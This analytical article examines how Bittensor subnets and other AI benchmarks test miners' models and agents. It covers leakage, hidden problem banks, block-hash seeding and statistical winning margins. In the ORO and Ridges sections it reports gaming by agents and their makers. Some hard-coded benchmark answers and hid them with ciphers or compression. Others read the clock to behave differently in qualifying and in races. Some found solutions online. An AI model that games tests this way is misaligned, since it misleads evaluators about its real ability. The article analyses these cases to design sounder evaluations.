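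An organiser can avoid most of this by using only changes whose code first appeared after the miner's entry. Checking the merge date isn't enough, because developers usually publish a proposed change before the project accepts it, sometimes weeks before.

The tests can also be too weak. Suppose the original change stopped a program from crashing on empty files, and the agent's test tries only one file, called "empty.txt". A solution that makes an exception for that filename would pass. The review in step 5 might catch such a test, but TAO Daily gives no figures on how many finished tasks are sound or how well high-scoring agents do elsewhere.

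### Future events and Numerai's stakes

If miners must commit to a forecast before an event, nobody can leak or memorise the answer because it doesn't exist yet, so the first part of the gap between score and ability comes only from chance. The second part can also be small, because a customer who wants share price forecasts cares about the same future prices that the test uses.

Numerai, a hedge fund that buys predictions from outside data scientists, has the longest experience with such a test. In its early tournament, prizes depended on how models did on historical data, and participants deliberately overfitted that data. One existing remedy, used by the reusable holdout, was to reveal less about the hidden data. In *Numeraire*, Craib, Bradway and colleagues (2017) thought that this spoiled the tournament for participants. They proposed instead that data scientists stake a new token, Numeraire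 (NMR), on how well their models would do on new data.

Each participant chose a stake, s, and a confidence, c, the number of NMR they would risk to win one dollar. After the waiting period, Numerai went through the participants from highest confidence to lowest until the prize money ran out. If a participant's model had a log loss below −ln 0.5 (about 0.693, the score for answering 50% every time), the participant won s/c dollars and got the stake back. Otherwise, the system destroyed the stake.

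Craib and colleagues give an example with a prize pool of $3,000:

| Confidence (c) | Stake in NMR (s) | Prize sought (s/c) | Better than guessing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | $2,000 | no | loses the stake |
| 4 | 2,000 | $500 | yes | wins $500 |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | $2,000 | yes | wins $2,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 | $5,000 | no | loses the stake |
| 0.5 | 300 | $600 | yes | wins the remaining $500 |

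If p is the chance that the model beats guessing and one dollar buys e NMR, the expected gain in dollars is

p × s/c − (1 − p) × s/e.

This is positive only when p is greater than c/(c + e). If NMR is worth one dollar, someone who bids a confidence of 2 risks $2 to win $1, so they must be right more than two-thirds of the time to expect a profit. People who know that their model merely fits old data will expect to lose money.

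Bids may be a less reliable sign of how much participants believe in their models than Craib and colleagues argue. A participant who bids higher is paid earlier but receives fewer dollars per token, so anyone who expects the money to last has a reason to bid low. Craib and colleagues recognised that another auction format makes honest bidding the best strategy, but they chose this one because it is simpler and resists collusion better. The stake also doesn't deter participants who sincerely overrate their own models.

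Numerai has since replaced the auction. Each stake now covers one model in one round, and Numerai returns it with a payout added or a loss deducted.

People could still exploit the payment formula when the answers were unknown. In *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered*, Numerai reported that three accounts had taken advantage of an asymmetry in a bonus for high-ranking models. If, for example, a good forecast earns 12 tokens and a bad one loses 10, someone who enters two opposite forecasts gains 2 whatever happens. Numerai reversed the payouts, returned the 120 NMR that the accounts had staked, and banned them. In *What's new with the Numerai tournament and comments (April 27, 2020)*, a participant, chimmlau (2020), thought the incident gave Numerai a convenient reason to end a bonus it couldn't afford without a firm cap.

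Good forecasts of a target may also be worth little to the buyer. Numerai pointed out in *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* that its own benchmark models already predicted its target well. Paying outsiders to do the same would add little, so the company planned to pay for what each model contributed beyond the others.

### How long forecasters wait for a reliable score

Numerai's main tournament switched from a 20-day target to a 60-day target for rounds starting on or after 28 August 2026, according to its monthly update. Participants' stakes stay locked for the longer period, and someone who changes a model in January has to wait until March for the first result.

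Even then, the result may be mostly luck. chimmlau (2020) saw Numerai models spend months in the top 20 and then fall out of the top 400 within four months, without a clear explanation. Participants also could not check the scores themselves, even though some Numerai staff were competing against them.

A forecasting market can need hundreds of events to tell a slightly better forecaster from a worse one. Suppose each of many unrelated events has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster always answers 60% while another always answers 50%. Scored by squared error, the first averages 0.24 and the second 0.25. The difference between their scores on a single event has a standard deviation of about 0.10, ten times the average lead, so it takes around 380 events before that lead is twice its standard error. It takes more if many of the events depend on the same election or war.

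Numinous, the forecasting market on SN6, collects agents instead of individual forecasts. This lets validators put every question to every agent, so miners cannot skip difficult events or those that take months to settle. Validators still have to wait for the events to settle before scoring the forecasts, and the sample is only as large as the number of separate events.

Synth shortens the wait by asking about prices over the next hour or the next 24 hours. Miners submit 1,000 simulated price paths for an asset, such as Bitcoin, gold or a share. Validators wait for the real prices, then calculate the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower for better forecasts:

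CRPS = (1/N) Σₙ |yₙ − x| − (1/2N²) Σₙ Σₘ |yₙ − yₘ|

Here x is the actual price change, N is the number of paths, and yₙ is the change along path n. The first term is the average error. The second rewards spread among the paths, which gives unsure miners a reason to show their uncertainty. With two paths, a miner who predicts no change on both scores 0 if the price stays still and 10 if it rises by 10 units. A miner who predicts a rise of 10 on one path and a fall of 10 on the other scores 5 in either case.

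Synth averages scores over ten days for the 24-hour contest and three days for the one-hour contest. It requests a new 24-hour forecast of each asset about once an hour, or roughly 240 in ten days, but these overlap heavily and cover only about ten separate days. Validators also score changes over 5 minutes, 30 minutes and 3 hours within each forecast, which provides many more observations. A miner's ranking on day-long movements is still likely to depend on whether those ten days were calm or turbulent.

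### Items made by rival miners

Some tasks, such as writing a good research report, have no answer key, and no future event will show which answer was right. For these tasks, Quinque and colleagues propose letting miners judge one another through a game they call generative adversarial mining. The name comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces imitations and another tries to spot them.

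In each round, a validator sets a question. Either a miner or a validator answers it, with equal probability, and a group of other miners guesses which one wrote the answer. Each round is worth one point. If seven of ten guessers are right, each of the seven gets 0.1 and the writer gets 0.3. If the writer is a validator, the system destroys the writer's share.

Validators have more resources, so their answers should be better. Macrocosmos' *Apex deep researcher* reports that validators on SN1 had about three minutes to answer and could use leading models, web searches and calculators, while miners had 20 seconds. To pass as validators, miners had to produce similar answers much faster. The guessers won by a wide margin, but the miners' answers became steadily more similar to the validators' and came close to parity.

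The game also rewarded only similarity to the validator's answers. A miner who corrects a validator's mistake, or whose answer is noticeably better, gives the guessers a clue. Once the answers become indistinguishable, guesses are random and the scores no longer provide any information. Quinque and colleagues suggest giving validators still more resources when this happens, which raises both the standard miners must match and the cost of the test.

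Miners might also cheat by telling one another which answers they wrote. If half the miners share this information and none of them wrote a given answer, the chance that it came from a validator rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Quinque and colleagues calculate that the group earns more by sharing, but that miners outside it earn more still, so members have a reason to leave. This result depends on the system destroying the validators' points, because if it shared them among the miners instead, collusion would be the best strategy. The argument also assumes that each miner is a separate person. Someone who owns 20 registrations gains by sharing information among them, with no risk that a member will leave the group.

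SN1 has since switched to competitions in which miners submit code and the best entry takes the whole reward. SN34, a market for detecting AI-generated images and video, also has rivals make the test items, but in a different way. BitMind (2025), the company behind SN34, introduced the design in August. Some miners submit detectors, while others make fake media and earn more when it fools the leading detectors. When detectors improve, old fakes no longer earn the extra reward, so their makers have to find new weaknesses in the detectors.

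BitMind's *GAS* explains why miners have to hand over the detector itself. Under the subnet's earlier rules, miners ran detectors on their own machines and sent back answers, so a miner who also made fakes could have kept a list of them and looked up the answers instead of detecting anything. Miners can still train their detectors on fakes that stay in the test, because the fakes go into a public collection.

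Checking the fakes is harder. Validators test whether an image matches the description given to the miner, which doesn't prove that a computer made it. A miner asked for a fake picture of a dog on a beach could submit a real photograph of one, and any detector that correctly called it real would lose points. BitMind plans to check watermarks and records of origin, which would make this harder.

### New tasks instead of new questions

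Gradients, the fine-tuning market on SN56, replaces the whole task each time. A customer or a validator supplies the dataset and the starting model. For customers' tasks, the test is close to real use because the customer chooses the data.

In the design that *Gradients* describes, each dataset has three parts. Miners receive the training part. The test part is a tenth of the data, up to 1,000 examples, and miners don't see it. For the synthetic part, a strong language model writes up to 300 new examples based on the originals. On text tasks the score is

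0.7 × test loss + 0.3 × synthetic loss.

A model with a test loss of 1.00 and a synthetic loss of 1.40 scores 1.12, so it ranks below a model with losses of 1.05 and 1.20, which scores 1.095. The synthetic part is meant to penalise models that fit the original examples too closely. But it also gives miners some reason to imitate the model that generated it, as on SN37, and it inherits any gaps in the customer's data.

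Christopher Subia-Waud of Rayon Labs, which developed Gradients, compared the market with commercial fine-tuning services in 180 experiments. Gradients had a lower loss than Hugging Face's AutoTrain in 82.8% of comparisons, and a lower loss than TogetherAI, Databricks and Google Cloud in every comparison. On average, it improved on AutoTrain by 11.8% and on TogetherAI by 42.1%. There were few comparisons with Databricks and Google Cloud, and few experiments on 70-billion-parameter models, where one run could cost over $10,000.

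These results come from the developer. Gradients trained 8 to 25 models for each task and kept the best, while the other services trained only one. Some of Gradients' advantage may come from the number of attempts rather than the miners' skill. A fairer test would give AutoTrain ten runs with different settings and keep the best.

Luck probably adds a little to the lead as well, because the market picks its winner partly by test loss and the comparison uses test loss too. If ten equally good models differ only by chance, the best will look about 1.5 standard errors better than it really is. That is unlikely to explain a 42% lead, but it could decide a close comparison.

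Gradients changed its method in July 2025, according to Bittensor's guide to *Gradients*. Miners now submit their training code, and the main validator runs it on its own machines without internet access. Up to 32 miners compete in a tournament that lasts about a week. The market has used only this method since October 2025.

Having miners submit training code instead of trained models makes it much harder to overfit a particular dataset. Miners who train a model themselves can study the data and try many settings before submitting, while submitted code has to work on data the miner hasn't seen. Miners can still tune their code to the kinds of model and dataset that tend to come up, so a tournament needs a varied and changing supply of tasks. The validator also has to pay for all the training, which miners used to pay for themselves.

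Rayon Labs runs the main validator, and miners have to trust it with both the hidden data and the results. Other validators audit it by downloading the task results from the past seven days and recalculating what each miner should earn. That would expose a wrong payment but not a false test result, because the auditors don't rerun the models.

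## Keep test items from miners until their entries are fixed

A new test item is useful only if miners can't change their entries after seeing it. A market therefore has to fix each entry before choosing the items.

### Fix the entry, then draw the items

A blockchain lets everyone check that things happened in this order. The method relies on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one digit in a model gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly build another model with the same one. The steps are:

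1. The miner writes the hash of the finished entry to the chain.
2. The chain adds more blocks, each with its own hash. The market uses one of these as a seed, the starting value for a program that picks test items at random. Anyone who runs the program with that seed gets the same items.
3. Validators download the entry, check it against the hash on the chain, and test it on those items.
4. The market publishes the items so that others can repeat the test, and then stops using them.

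SN37, where miners already record each model on the chain, uses a version of this. Validators use the hash of a recent block to seed some of the random choices that determine the test data. Macrocosmos introduced the seed so that validators would test on more similar data. Macrocosmos also made validators wait before picking up new submissions, because otherwise a miner who knew the seed could submit a model tailored to it.

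Suppose validators skipped that wait, and a public program turned each seed into 400 questions with answers. A miner could run the program as soon as the block appeared, train a model on the answers and submit it within the hour. Even without any training, a miner with 100 equally good models could test them all on the 400 questions and submit the best scorer. If the standard error is 2 points and the models' chance errors are independent, its score will be about 5 points too high.

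The wait has to be longer than the age of the oldest seed in use. If an entry arrives at block c and waits D blocks, and seeds can be up to A blocks old, its first test uses a seed from block c + D − A or later. That seed is certain to be newer than the entry only if D is greater than A. With a block every 12 seconds, a market that keeps each seed for an hour must make entries wait more than 300 blocks.

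Step 4 matters most when the pool of items is small. If a market has 1,000 questions, draws 100 for each test and puts them back, miners who save the published questions will have about 65% of the pool after ten tests. Retiring the questions prevents this but empties the pool after ten tests, so somebody has to write more.

Whoever produces the block can also manipulate the seed. They can change the block's hash, for instance by leaving out a transaction, and might keep trying until the draw suits a particular miner.

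### How miners hard-coded ORO's answers

The company ORO runs SN15, a market that pays miners for software agents that shop. *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes its original test, a published benchmark called ShoppingBench. An agent gets a request, such as one for a black waist bag under $20 from a shop rated at least 4.5 stars. It must search a fixed catalogue and recommend a product that meets every condition. In its early months, SN15 paid a single winner about $5,000 a day, according to ORO's *We gave away 85000 in the past 21 days*.

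Schilbe reports in *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* that, within weeks, agents that did no shopping dominated the leaderboard with scores above 90%. The problems were public, so miners had found the right products in advance and written the products' identifiers into the agents' code. Such an agent only had to recognise the request and return the stored answer. Its record of "reasoning" might be just the word "Processing."

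When ORO began scanning submitted code, miners started disguising the answers. Some used a Caesar cipher, which shifts every character by a fixed amount. With a shift of three, the identifier 4821 becomes 7154. Others planted words from the test problems in lists and prompts to skew the results.

The scanner parses each program to find disguised identifiers, compares hashes to catch resubmitted code, and searches the program's text for phrases from the problems. ORO's current *Code Requirements* ban modules that encode or compress data, copies of the grading code, and vocabulary lists that fit only the current problems. ORO automatically bans the registration key of any entry with hard-coded task identifiers, though the miner can register again under another key.

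These rules also restrict honest miners. They forbid tables of units or attribute names, even general ones that could help an agent with any shopping task. ORO's *Changelog* records several adjustments made because the scanner was rejecting legitimate code.

### Two phases and a hidden problem bank

Schilbe concluded that determined cheats would always adapt faster than the scanner, so ORO had to make cheating unprofitable. ORO split the contest into two phases. In the qualifying phase, agents attempt 30 public problems and miners quickly see how they did. Agents that score high enough enter a daily race, which alone decides who wins. The race uses 30 hidden problems of the same kinds but with different requests and products, so miners can't reuse stored answers to the public ones.

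An agent that has stored the answer for "a red wireless speaker under $50" could also recognise a reworded version, such as "a wireless speaker in red, up to $50". ORO therefore groups problems that differ only in wording, attribute order or similar details, and keeps each group entirely public or entirely hidden.

The qualifying bar is a percentage of the last winner's race score, so it rises as agents improve. It started at 90%. ORO raised it to 95% and then 97.5%, but went back to 90% after the stricter bar kept out too many competitive agents. Chance explains some of these exclusions. The table assumes that the last winner scored 60% and that a new agent also solves 60% of such problems on average. It ignores any deduction for poor reasoning.

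| Bar, as a share of the winner's score | Score needed | Problems needed out of 30 | Chance that the new agent misses the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 17 | 29% |
| 95% | 57% | 18 | 42% |
| 97.5% | 58.5% | 18 | 42% |

ORO also has a language model judge each agent's reasoning and tool calls. The judge sets a coefficient between 0.3 and 1.0 that multiplies the agent's score, so an agent that gets 90% from stored answers could end up with 27%, behind an honest agent with 55%. ORO found that two of the several models it used as judges differed from the rest by roughly 25 to 29 points, so an agent's rank depended on when the miner submitted it. ORO removed those two models and began giving the judge a log of the calls each agent had actually made, which an agent cannot fake by writing a convincing account of its reasoning.

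Schilbe reports that in the first three races, agents that did well in qualifying also did well on the hidden problems, and that ORO caught and removed hard-coders during the races. This is the company's own account and includes no scores. The agents had also passed the code scan and faced the judge, so we can't tell how much the hidden problems contributed.

### What ORO changed after the first races

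Hard-coding continued in the fourth race, where cheating agents scrambled and compressed their stored answers. ORO blocked the functions they had used in response. An agent could still get into a race using stored answers to the public problems, though it couldn't win with them.

Because races began at a fixed time, 19:00 UTC, an agent could also read the clock, use stored answers during qualifying and switch to another method for the race. ORO now requires each agent to use the same strategy in both phases. The agent may choose its method based on the request or the search results, but not on the time, the validator's identity or anything else outside the task.

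ORO had been reusing some of its hidden problems, although Schilbe wrote that no agent, miner or validator had ever seen them. The reuse is clear from a later update, which made problems from recent races "much less likely to be selected again". ORO was also publishing detailed records of agents' runs. It now withholds race records until the race is over, which stops miners from copying methods during the race but doesn't protect problems that ORO reuses in later races.

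ORO doubled each race to 60 problems. For an agent that solves 60% of them, this cuts the standard error of its score from 8.9 percentage points to 6.3. ORO also had people help review every qualifier's code before the race counted. It ended this review on 27 September 2026 and now relies on checks at submission.

Even with hidden problems, most leading agents on ORO relied on fixed rules rather than the general reasoning that Schilbe had predicted. When Bansal and colleagues inspected a race winner, they found about 1,850 lines of ordinary Python code that searched the catalogue by fixed rules and used a language model only to classify requests, score matches and explain the recommendation. Such a program can handle problems it hasn't seen because they use the same catalogue and the same kinds of condition as the public ones. That makes it useful to the catalogue's owner, but perhaps not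 to a shop with different tools.

By late September 2026, ORO had replaced ShoppingBench with its own test, ORO Bench. It has seven kinds of task, and agents don't find out which tools they can use until a task begins. This makes fixed search rules harder to write. The qualifying tasks are still public, and the race tasks are still hidden.

### Public coding problems on Ridges

Ridges, the market on SN62, had a similar problem with agents that fix software. It tested them on SWE-bench, a public set of real bugs from Python projects, and their scores rose by an average of 5.2% a week. According to TAO Daily's *Ridges AI Raises the Bar with Ridges v5*, the operators worried that agents were learning the dataset instead of becoming more capable. The operators had been reading the agents' code themselves and banning agents that gamed the test, but this took too much work and didn't suit a network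 that anyone can join.

Ridges then added Polyglot, a benchmark that tests writing new code in six languages. Miners had to train a wider range of skills, but the change did little to stop them from storing answers, because Polyglot is also public. Ridges later planned to turn recently accepted code changes into new problems, according to *Ridges x Subnet Summer* in TAO Daily, a Bittensor trade publication. TAO Daily does not report how many agents Ridges banned or how much they had stored.

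Outside Bittensor, OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of these problems. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI found that some tests rejected correct solutions and that scores increasingly depended on whether a model had been trained on the material.

### Who holds the hidden items

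Public items let outsiders check a market's results. SWE-bench publishes records of agents' runs, so when people discovered that agents could find solutions in a project's version history, they could check which results this had affected. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends publishing such records, or at least a representative subset of tasks, while withholding others.

The drawback is that miners can learn whatever outsiders can check. Some entries to Terminal-Bench, a public test for agents that work at a computer's command line, found its solutions on the internet. Terminal-Bench now requires a full record of every successful run and gives no credit for solutions found this way, according to its *Leaderboard integrity update*.

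Whoever keeps the hidden items might leak them or choose them to favour an entrant. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, point out that a company that keeps the test can have a conflict of interest if it also sells services to the firms it ranks. They recommend hiding the questions and answers but publishing what the test measures, how it works and the evidence that it is valid. For example, the owner of the SAT, a US college admission test, keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

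A market can also keep the exact weights of its tasks secret. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model in which the organiser announces two possible sets of weights and later picks one at random. Suppose coding counts for 70% and mathematics for 30%, or the other way round. A miner who trains only for coding risks a low score if mathematics gets the larger weight, so a cautious miner prepares for both. The hash of a later block could determine both the weights and the test items.

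Validators can also leak hidden items. According to Schilbe, a market has "no durable secret" when validators can collude with miners. Adding validators raises the risk, because one leak is enough. If each validator has an independent 2% chance of leaking the items, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with ten validators (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 33% with 20. Falsifying the final scores is harder, because it requires validators with about half of the stake.

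However, Lui and Sun found that on the median subnet the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held enough for a 51% majority. A miner allied with such a majority doesn't need to know the test items, because the majority can decide the scores. These figures include miners, who may have little reason to hold stake, but among validators alone the top 1% still held a median of 66%. The records end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the present figures may differ.

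Lui and Sun suggest capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile, which would raise the number of wallets needed for a majority. But a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting their stake among several wallets, unless the network could tell that the wallets had the same owner.

ORO has several validators test each agent and averages their results, but it keeps control of the hidden tasks. It also publishes each validator's score for every agent in a race, so outsiders can look for a validator that consistently favours the same miner. According to ORO's *Evaluation Lifecycle*, every evaluation records the hash of the task set it must use, so a later change of tasks cannot affect an agent that is already waiting. Outsiders cannot use that hash to check the hidden tasks, because ORO keeps them internal.

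A market could reduce this reliance on the keeper by using the blockchain to select tasks from a hidden bank. The organiser would write several thousand tasks and publish a hash of the whole collection before entries opened. After entries closed, a block's hash would pick 60 tasks, and validators would receive only those. A leak at that point could not help any miner, because the entries would already be fixed. Publishing the collection at the end of the season would let anyone check it against the original hash to see whether the organiser had swapped any tasks. The hash would not stop the organiser from giving the collection to a friend at the start.

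Hidden tasks can also leak through the services that agents use. Anyone who tests a model through its maker's online service sends the questions to the maker, who may store them. On ORO, miners pay for their agents' calls to language models through their own accounts with a provider. If the account stores the text of those calls, the miner can read the hidden tasks after the race, which is another reason to use each task only once.

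### Whether hidden tests stay useful for longer

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests. A test is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest level anyone has reached, that it can no longer rank them. For each of 60 language-model benchmarks, the researchers divided the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get R. They then calculated an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the scores converge. The index was at least 0.7 on 29 benchmarks, which they counted as high saturation.

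This is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. About half of the 60 were saturated, so we would expect two of the four private ones to be saturated if secrecy had no effect, and one if it halved the rate. A sample of four is too small to distinguish these cases.

The index also makes large tests look more saturated than an ordinary statistical comparison would. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of test items with its square root to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the first model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on 10,000 questions. The index counts these as 100 questions and gives 0.82, which is high saturation. With the real number of questions, the gap is 4.5 standard errors and the index is practically zero. When the full numbers were used, the benchmarks ranked in a similar order, with a rank correlation of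 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category.

Saturation is also different from overfitting. Models can saturate a hidden test by mastering the task, and a public test can still rank entries clearly if some have stored more answers than others. ORO's experience is more direct evidence about a paid market. Agents that did no shopping scored over 90% once their makers could see the problems.

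A benchmark's age and size had the most consistent links with saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests and regular renewal, including rotating hidden subsets. They had no data on how benchmarks changed after release, so they could not measure how much rotation helps.

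## Set the margin for winning and the rule for payment

An entry can come first on new, secret items by luck, so the organiser has to decide how far ahead a challenger must finish to replace the incumbent, the entry now in first place. The size of the prize matters too, because it determines how hard miners will try to win by luck or by fitting the test.

### SN9's rule of 2024

SN9's contest between whole models is over, but Macrocosmos and colleagues published its formulas along with the problems they caused. Validators scored the n models in these steps:

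1. They drew random pages from the test corpus and divided them into m equal batches.
2. They had each model write some text, and gave an infinite loss to any model that kept repeating itself.
3. They calculated the perplexity of every remaining model on every batch.
4. For each pair of models and each batch, they multiplied the earlier model's perplexity by 1 − ε, with ε = 0.005. The model with the lower result won the batch.
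5. They calculated each model's win rate, R = wins / ((n − 1) × m).
6. They turned win rates into payment weights with a softmax, a formula that gives model i a share of exp(Rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ/T). The "temperature" T was 0.01.
7. They averaged the new weights with those from earlier rounds.

The discount in step 4 is the winning margin, the minimum improvement a challenger must show. SN9's best 7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 8.593 on FineWeb-Edu. With the discount, a challenger needs a perplexity below about 8.550 to win, so one at 8.560 loses even though it is the better model. The margin applies to each batch separately, so a challenger close to the limit wins some batches and loses others.

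An organiser who copies this rule needs to state whether the percentage applies to perplexity or to the average log loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average log loss, so taking 0.5% off the log loss instead would lower the limit to about 8.50, which requires roughly twice the improvement.

The softmax turns small differences in win rate into large differences in pay. A lead of three percentage points gives a model about 20 times (e³) the weight of its rival. Macrocosmos and colleagues put the best model's share at 96%, but this depends on how many models compete. If each of n models beats every worse one on every batch, neighbours in the ranking differ by 1/(n − 1) in win rate. The best model then gets 96% of the pay with 32 models but only 63% with 101. An exact copy of it would come second and get 4% with 32 models and 23% with 101. According to Macrocosmos, SN9 later paid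 only the top model in each competition, which would leave a second-place copy with nothing.

### Copies and hoarded models

SN9 required miners to publish their models, so anyone could download the best one and train it further. Anyone could also change a few of its weights slightly and resubmit it. Suppose ten miners do this and there is no margin. If only chance separates the original from the ten copies, a copy will come first ten times out of eleven.

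With the margin, a copy loses every batch on which its changes improve on the original by less than 0.5%. *Validator*, the guide for people running SN9's test, says that miners "can and should copy other miners", but that copies will win less often until they improve by the full margin.

The same rule shuts out honest miners with small improvements. A miner who finds a 0.2% gain earns nothing for it and has to keep it private until further gains bring the total past 0.5%.

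The incumbent has a stronger reason to hoard, because first place pays the same whether the lead is 0.6% or 2%. Suppose a miner has trained a model with a perplexity of 8.42, while the incumbent's is 8.593. Submitting it would win, but would also give every rival a better model to start from. The miner is better off submitting a version just under 8.55 and releasing better versions as rivals catch up. Macrocosmos and colleagues recognised this as a design flaw, though they expected the loss to fall steeply as long as two competing miners were hoarding.

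Miners can also sabotage the models they have to publish. One method shrinks the weights in front of a normalisation layer. The layer rescales its input, so the model still works, but anyone who trains it further gets vanishingly small updates to those weights. Another method enlarges weights attached to rarely active neurons, which barely affects the test score but makes further training diverge. Macrocosmos and colleagues monitored submissions for both.

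On 8 August 2024 they started a parallel competition with a margin of 0.1%, and they planned a margin that shrinks over time. In the later code that *Validator* describes, the margin depends on the age of the earlier model. If it falls steadily from 0.5% to 0.1% over ten days, for example, a rival with a 0.3% improvement can win after five days. An incumbent holding back a better model therefore has to release it by then or risk losing first place.

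A shrinking margin also makes it easier to win by luck. If the measured difference between two models has a standard error of 0.1%, an equally good copy has to get lucky by five standard errors to win on the first day, but by only one on the tenth, which has a 16% chance of happening in a single test. The margin should therefore stop shrinking well before it is as small as the standard error.

On SN1, Macrocosmos keeps the winner's code hidden for a set period, so the winner can earn from it before others build on it. It also destroys a growing share of the winner's pay the longer nobody beats the entry. Winners therefore lose pay by holding back improvements, but if any small improvement resets that share, they can still release their improvements one at a time.

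### How luck replaces the incumbent

To tell how often an entry will beat a percentage margin by luck, the organiser has to compare the margin with the standard error of the difference between the two entries' scores.

Suppose 300 challengers arrive, each as good as the incumbent, and the chance errors follow a normal distribution. If the winning margin is two standard errors, 2.3% of them, or about 7, will win by chance. If it is three, 0.13% will win, or about 0.4 on average. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder, which uses a step of one standard error, to limit what scores reveal. If a market used that step to decide payment, about 48 would win.

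These averages hold even if the challengers' errors are correlated, for instance because they all faced the incumbent on the same items. The correlation does affect the chance of at least one lucky winner, which is 99.9% at the lower bar and 33% at the higher one if the errors are independent. Fewer challengers will get through if most are worse than the incumbent, and more will if the organiser has underestimated the standard error.

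A higher bar also rejects more real improvements:

| True lead of the challenger | Chance of passing a bar of 2 SE | Chance of passing a bar of 3 SE |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 1 SE | 16% | 2.3% |
| 2 SE | 50% | 16% |
| 3 SE | 84% | 50% |
| 4 SE | 98% | 84% |

Reducing the standard error avoids this trade-off. Four times as many items halve the standard error, so a lead of two standard errors becomes a lead of four, and its chance of passing the higher bar rises from 16% to 84%.

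Testing both entries on the same questions also makes the comparison more precise, without adding any questions. Suppose two models each answer 80% of 400 questions correctly. With separate sets of questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. With a shared set, only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If those make up 8% of the set, the standard error is √(0.08/400), or 1.4 points. Separate sets would need four times as many questions to match that.

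The incumbent also needs a new test for each challenge. An equally good challenger that clears a bar of two standard errors has an average measured lead of 2.4 standard errors. If the market stored that score, later challengers would have to beat a score inflated by luck.

### What SN97 learned about its margin

On SN97, miners train a small model to imitate a large one, and the best entry takes all the pay. In March 2026, unarbos' *Distil*, the market's code repository, set the margin for beating the incumbent at 1%, with the incumbent and challengers tested on the same 40 prompts. If the incumbent's distance from the large model was 0.097, a challenger's had to be less than 0.096.

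By May, SN97 combined more than 25 measures into one score and required a challenger to beat the incumbent by 3%. A later edition of unarbos' *Distil* estimates that random variation alone was replacing the incumbent in about 27% of rounds. At that rate, the chance of at least one such replacement in ten rounds is 96%.

On 10 May the developers raised the margin to 5%. Together with more questions per measure and a score that averaged the five weakest measures instead of three, this cut the rate of lucky changes to less than 6% per round. At that rate, the chance of at least one lucky change in ten rounds is still about 50%. Three days later the developers went back to averaging the three weakest measures, so the rate may have risen above 6%.

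SN97 retests the incumbent on new items every round but tests each other model only once, then chooses the winner from all recorded scores. A model that was lucky in an earlier round can therefore take first place when the incumbent has an unlucky retest. Choosing the winner this way loses part of the benefit of shared items.

### Teutonic's confidence bound

Teutonic, which has run on SN3 since April 2026, adjusts the winning margin to the noise in each comparison. Anyone may submit a model with the required architecture, and the incumbent receives all the miners' pay. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reports that validators compared models on 10,000 samples at launch.

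dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the page for the competition's published model, describes how a contest works. The hash of the submission's block and the current mixture of datasets determine the test sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. For every sequence, the evaluator subtracts the challenger's loss from the incumbent's. It then uses a bootstrap: it draws a random sample of these differences, allowing repeats, and calculates the average. It does this 10,000 times, and the value that only 0.1% of the averages fall below becomes the lower bound on the challenger's lead. The challenger wins if this bound is above 0.0015.

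For a large sample, this requires a measured lead of 0.0015 plus about 3.1 standard errors. If the differences on 10,000 sequences have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.0005 and the challenger needs a measured lead of about 0.0030. With 2,500 sequences, it would need 0.0046. The minimum advantage alone is smaller than SN9's margin, since reducing log loss by 0.0015 lowers perplexity by 0.15%.

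Between 2 June and 10 August 2026, Teutonic ran 2,163 contests, and challengers won 203 of them. Even if every challenger had been better by exactly the minimum, only about two would have won by luck. Nearly all of the 203 were therefore real improvements on the test distribution, provided the sequences were independent. If several came from one document, they would contain less information than the bootstrap assumes.

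The average winner stayed in first place for about eight hours, which made holding back a better model risky. But the model that dendriteholdings published as the best was winner number 191, from 1 August, even though twelve later models had each beaten their predecessor on the payment test. Either "best" refers to another measure, or the data mixture changed so that successive wins did not add up to overall improvement. A confidence bound protects against luck on the current test, but it cannot guarantee progress on anything else.

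### Ralph's noise comes from training

On SN40, Ralph pays for improvements to a training recipe, such as a new learning rate schedule. Training is a larger source of noise than the test items, because the same recipe produces a slightly different model with each random seed. A longer test would not remove this variation.

Ralph's developers trained a 125-million-parameter model ten times, each with a different random seed. The loss on held-out text had a standard deviation of 0.006 bits per byte across the runs, and they set the margin for winning at 0.013, twice the unrounded standard deviation.

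A margin of two standard deviations lets through 2.3% of challengers that are only as good as the incumbent, provided the incumbent's score is an average over many runs. If the market trains each recipe only once, both scores contain noise, and the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of either score. The margin is then only 1.4 standard deviations of the difference, and 8% of equal challengers get past it, or about 24 out of 300.

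Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise. A 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation goes from about 0.004 to 0.012, so the margin could be anywhere from one to three true standard deviations. Ralph has since moved to a test with three model sizes and a hidden set of tasks, and that test needs its own noise measurement.

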